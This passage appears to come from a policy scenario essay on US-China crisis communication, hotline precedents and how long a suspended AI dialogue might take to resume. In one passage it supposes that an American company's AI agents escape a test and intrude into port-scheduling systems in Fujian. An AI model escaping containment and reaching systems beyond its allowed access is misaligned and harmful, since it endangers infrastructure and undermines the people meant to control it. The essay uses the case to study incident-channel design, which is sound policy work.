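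A call between the presidents could take most of a week. According to War on the Rocks, they had no hotline during the Taiwan crises of 1995 and 1996, and the two governments announced one only in April 1998. The hotline did not make Jiang answer any sooner in 1999. War on the Rocks also reports that Chinese leaders sometimes deliberately created uncertainty in a crisis to make up for being the weaker side. If so, some of the silence would be intentional, and better equipment would not prevent it.

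Suppose that in the second week, an American company's AI agents escape from a test and get into the computers that schedule ships at a port in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. The incident channel is meant for events like this. Chinese officers could easily mistake the intrusion for preparation for a blockade, and above all they would want to know whether the US government had ordered it.

Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and keep attribution out of it. That rule prevents arguments in calm times, but here it would bar the most useful message, a government's statement that it was not behind the incident. The channel needs an exception for such statements. There is a precedent in 1967, when Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin why American aircraft were flying towards the *Liberty*. Beijing might not believe a bare denial, but it would have more reason to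 believe one that came with the network addresses the agents were using and a way to shut the agents off, because Chinese engineers could test both within the hour.

By the summer of 2027 the two governments would probably be talking about trade again. Climate talks resumed three months after the 2022 suspension, and WTO talks resumed four months after the 1999 suspension. If Beijing had treated AI as a trade issue, the AI dialogue might resume at about the same time, most likely after a meeting between the presidents. The experts could keep meeting in Dubai or Munich through the summer, provided neither government had made it a crime to attend.

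The delay would be much longer if Beijing had treated AI as a security issue. The military talks it cut off in August 2022 took between 17 and 25 months to resume. A similar suspension starting in April 2027 would end between September 2028 and May 2029, and a new American president takes office in January 2029. Nixon and Reagan each took about ten months to open their first arms-control talks. If the new president took as long, a dialogue suspended over Taiwan in the spring of 2027 might not meet again until the end of 2029.

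Most of these precedents would be useless if the two armed forces fought each other, since none of the earlier crises involved fighting. The closest case is the 2001 collision off Hainan, which killed a Chinese pilot. Officers from both sides met under the maritime agreement 17 days later because each government wanted something from the other.
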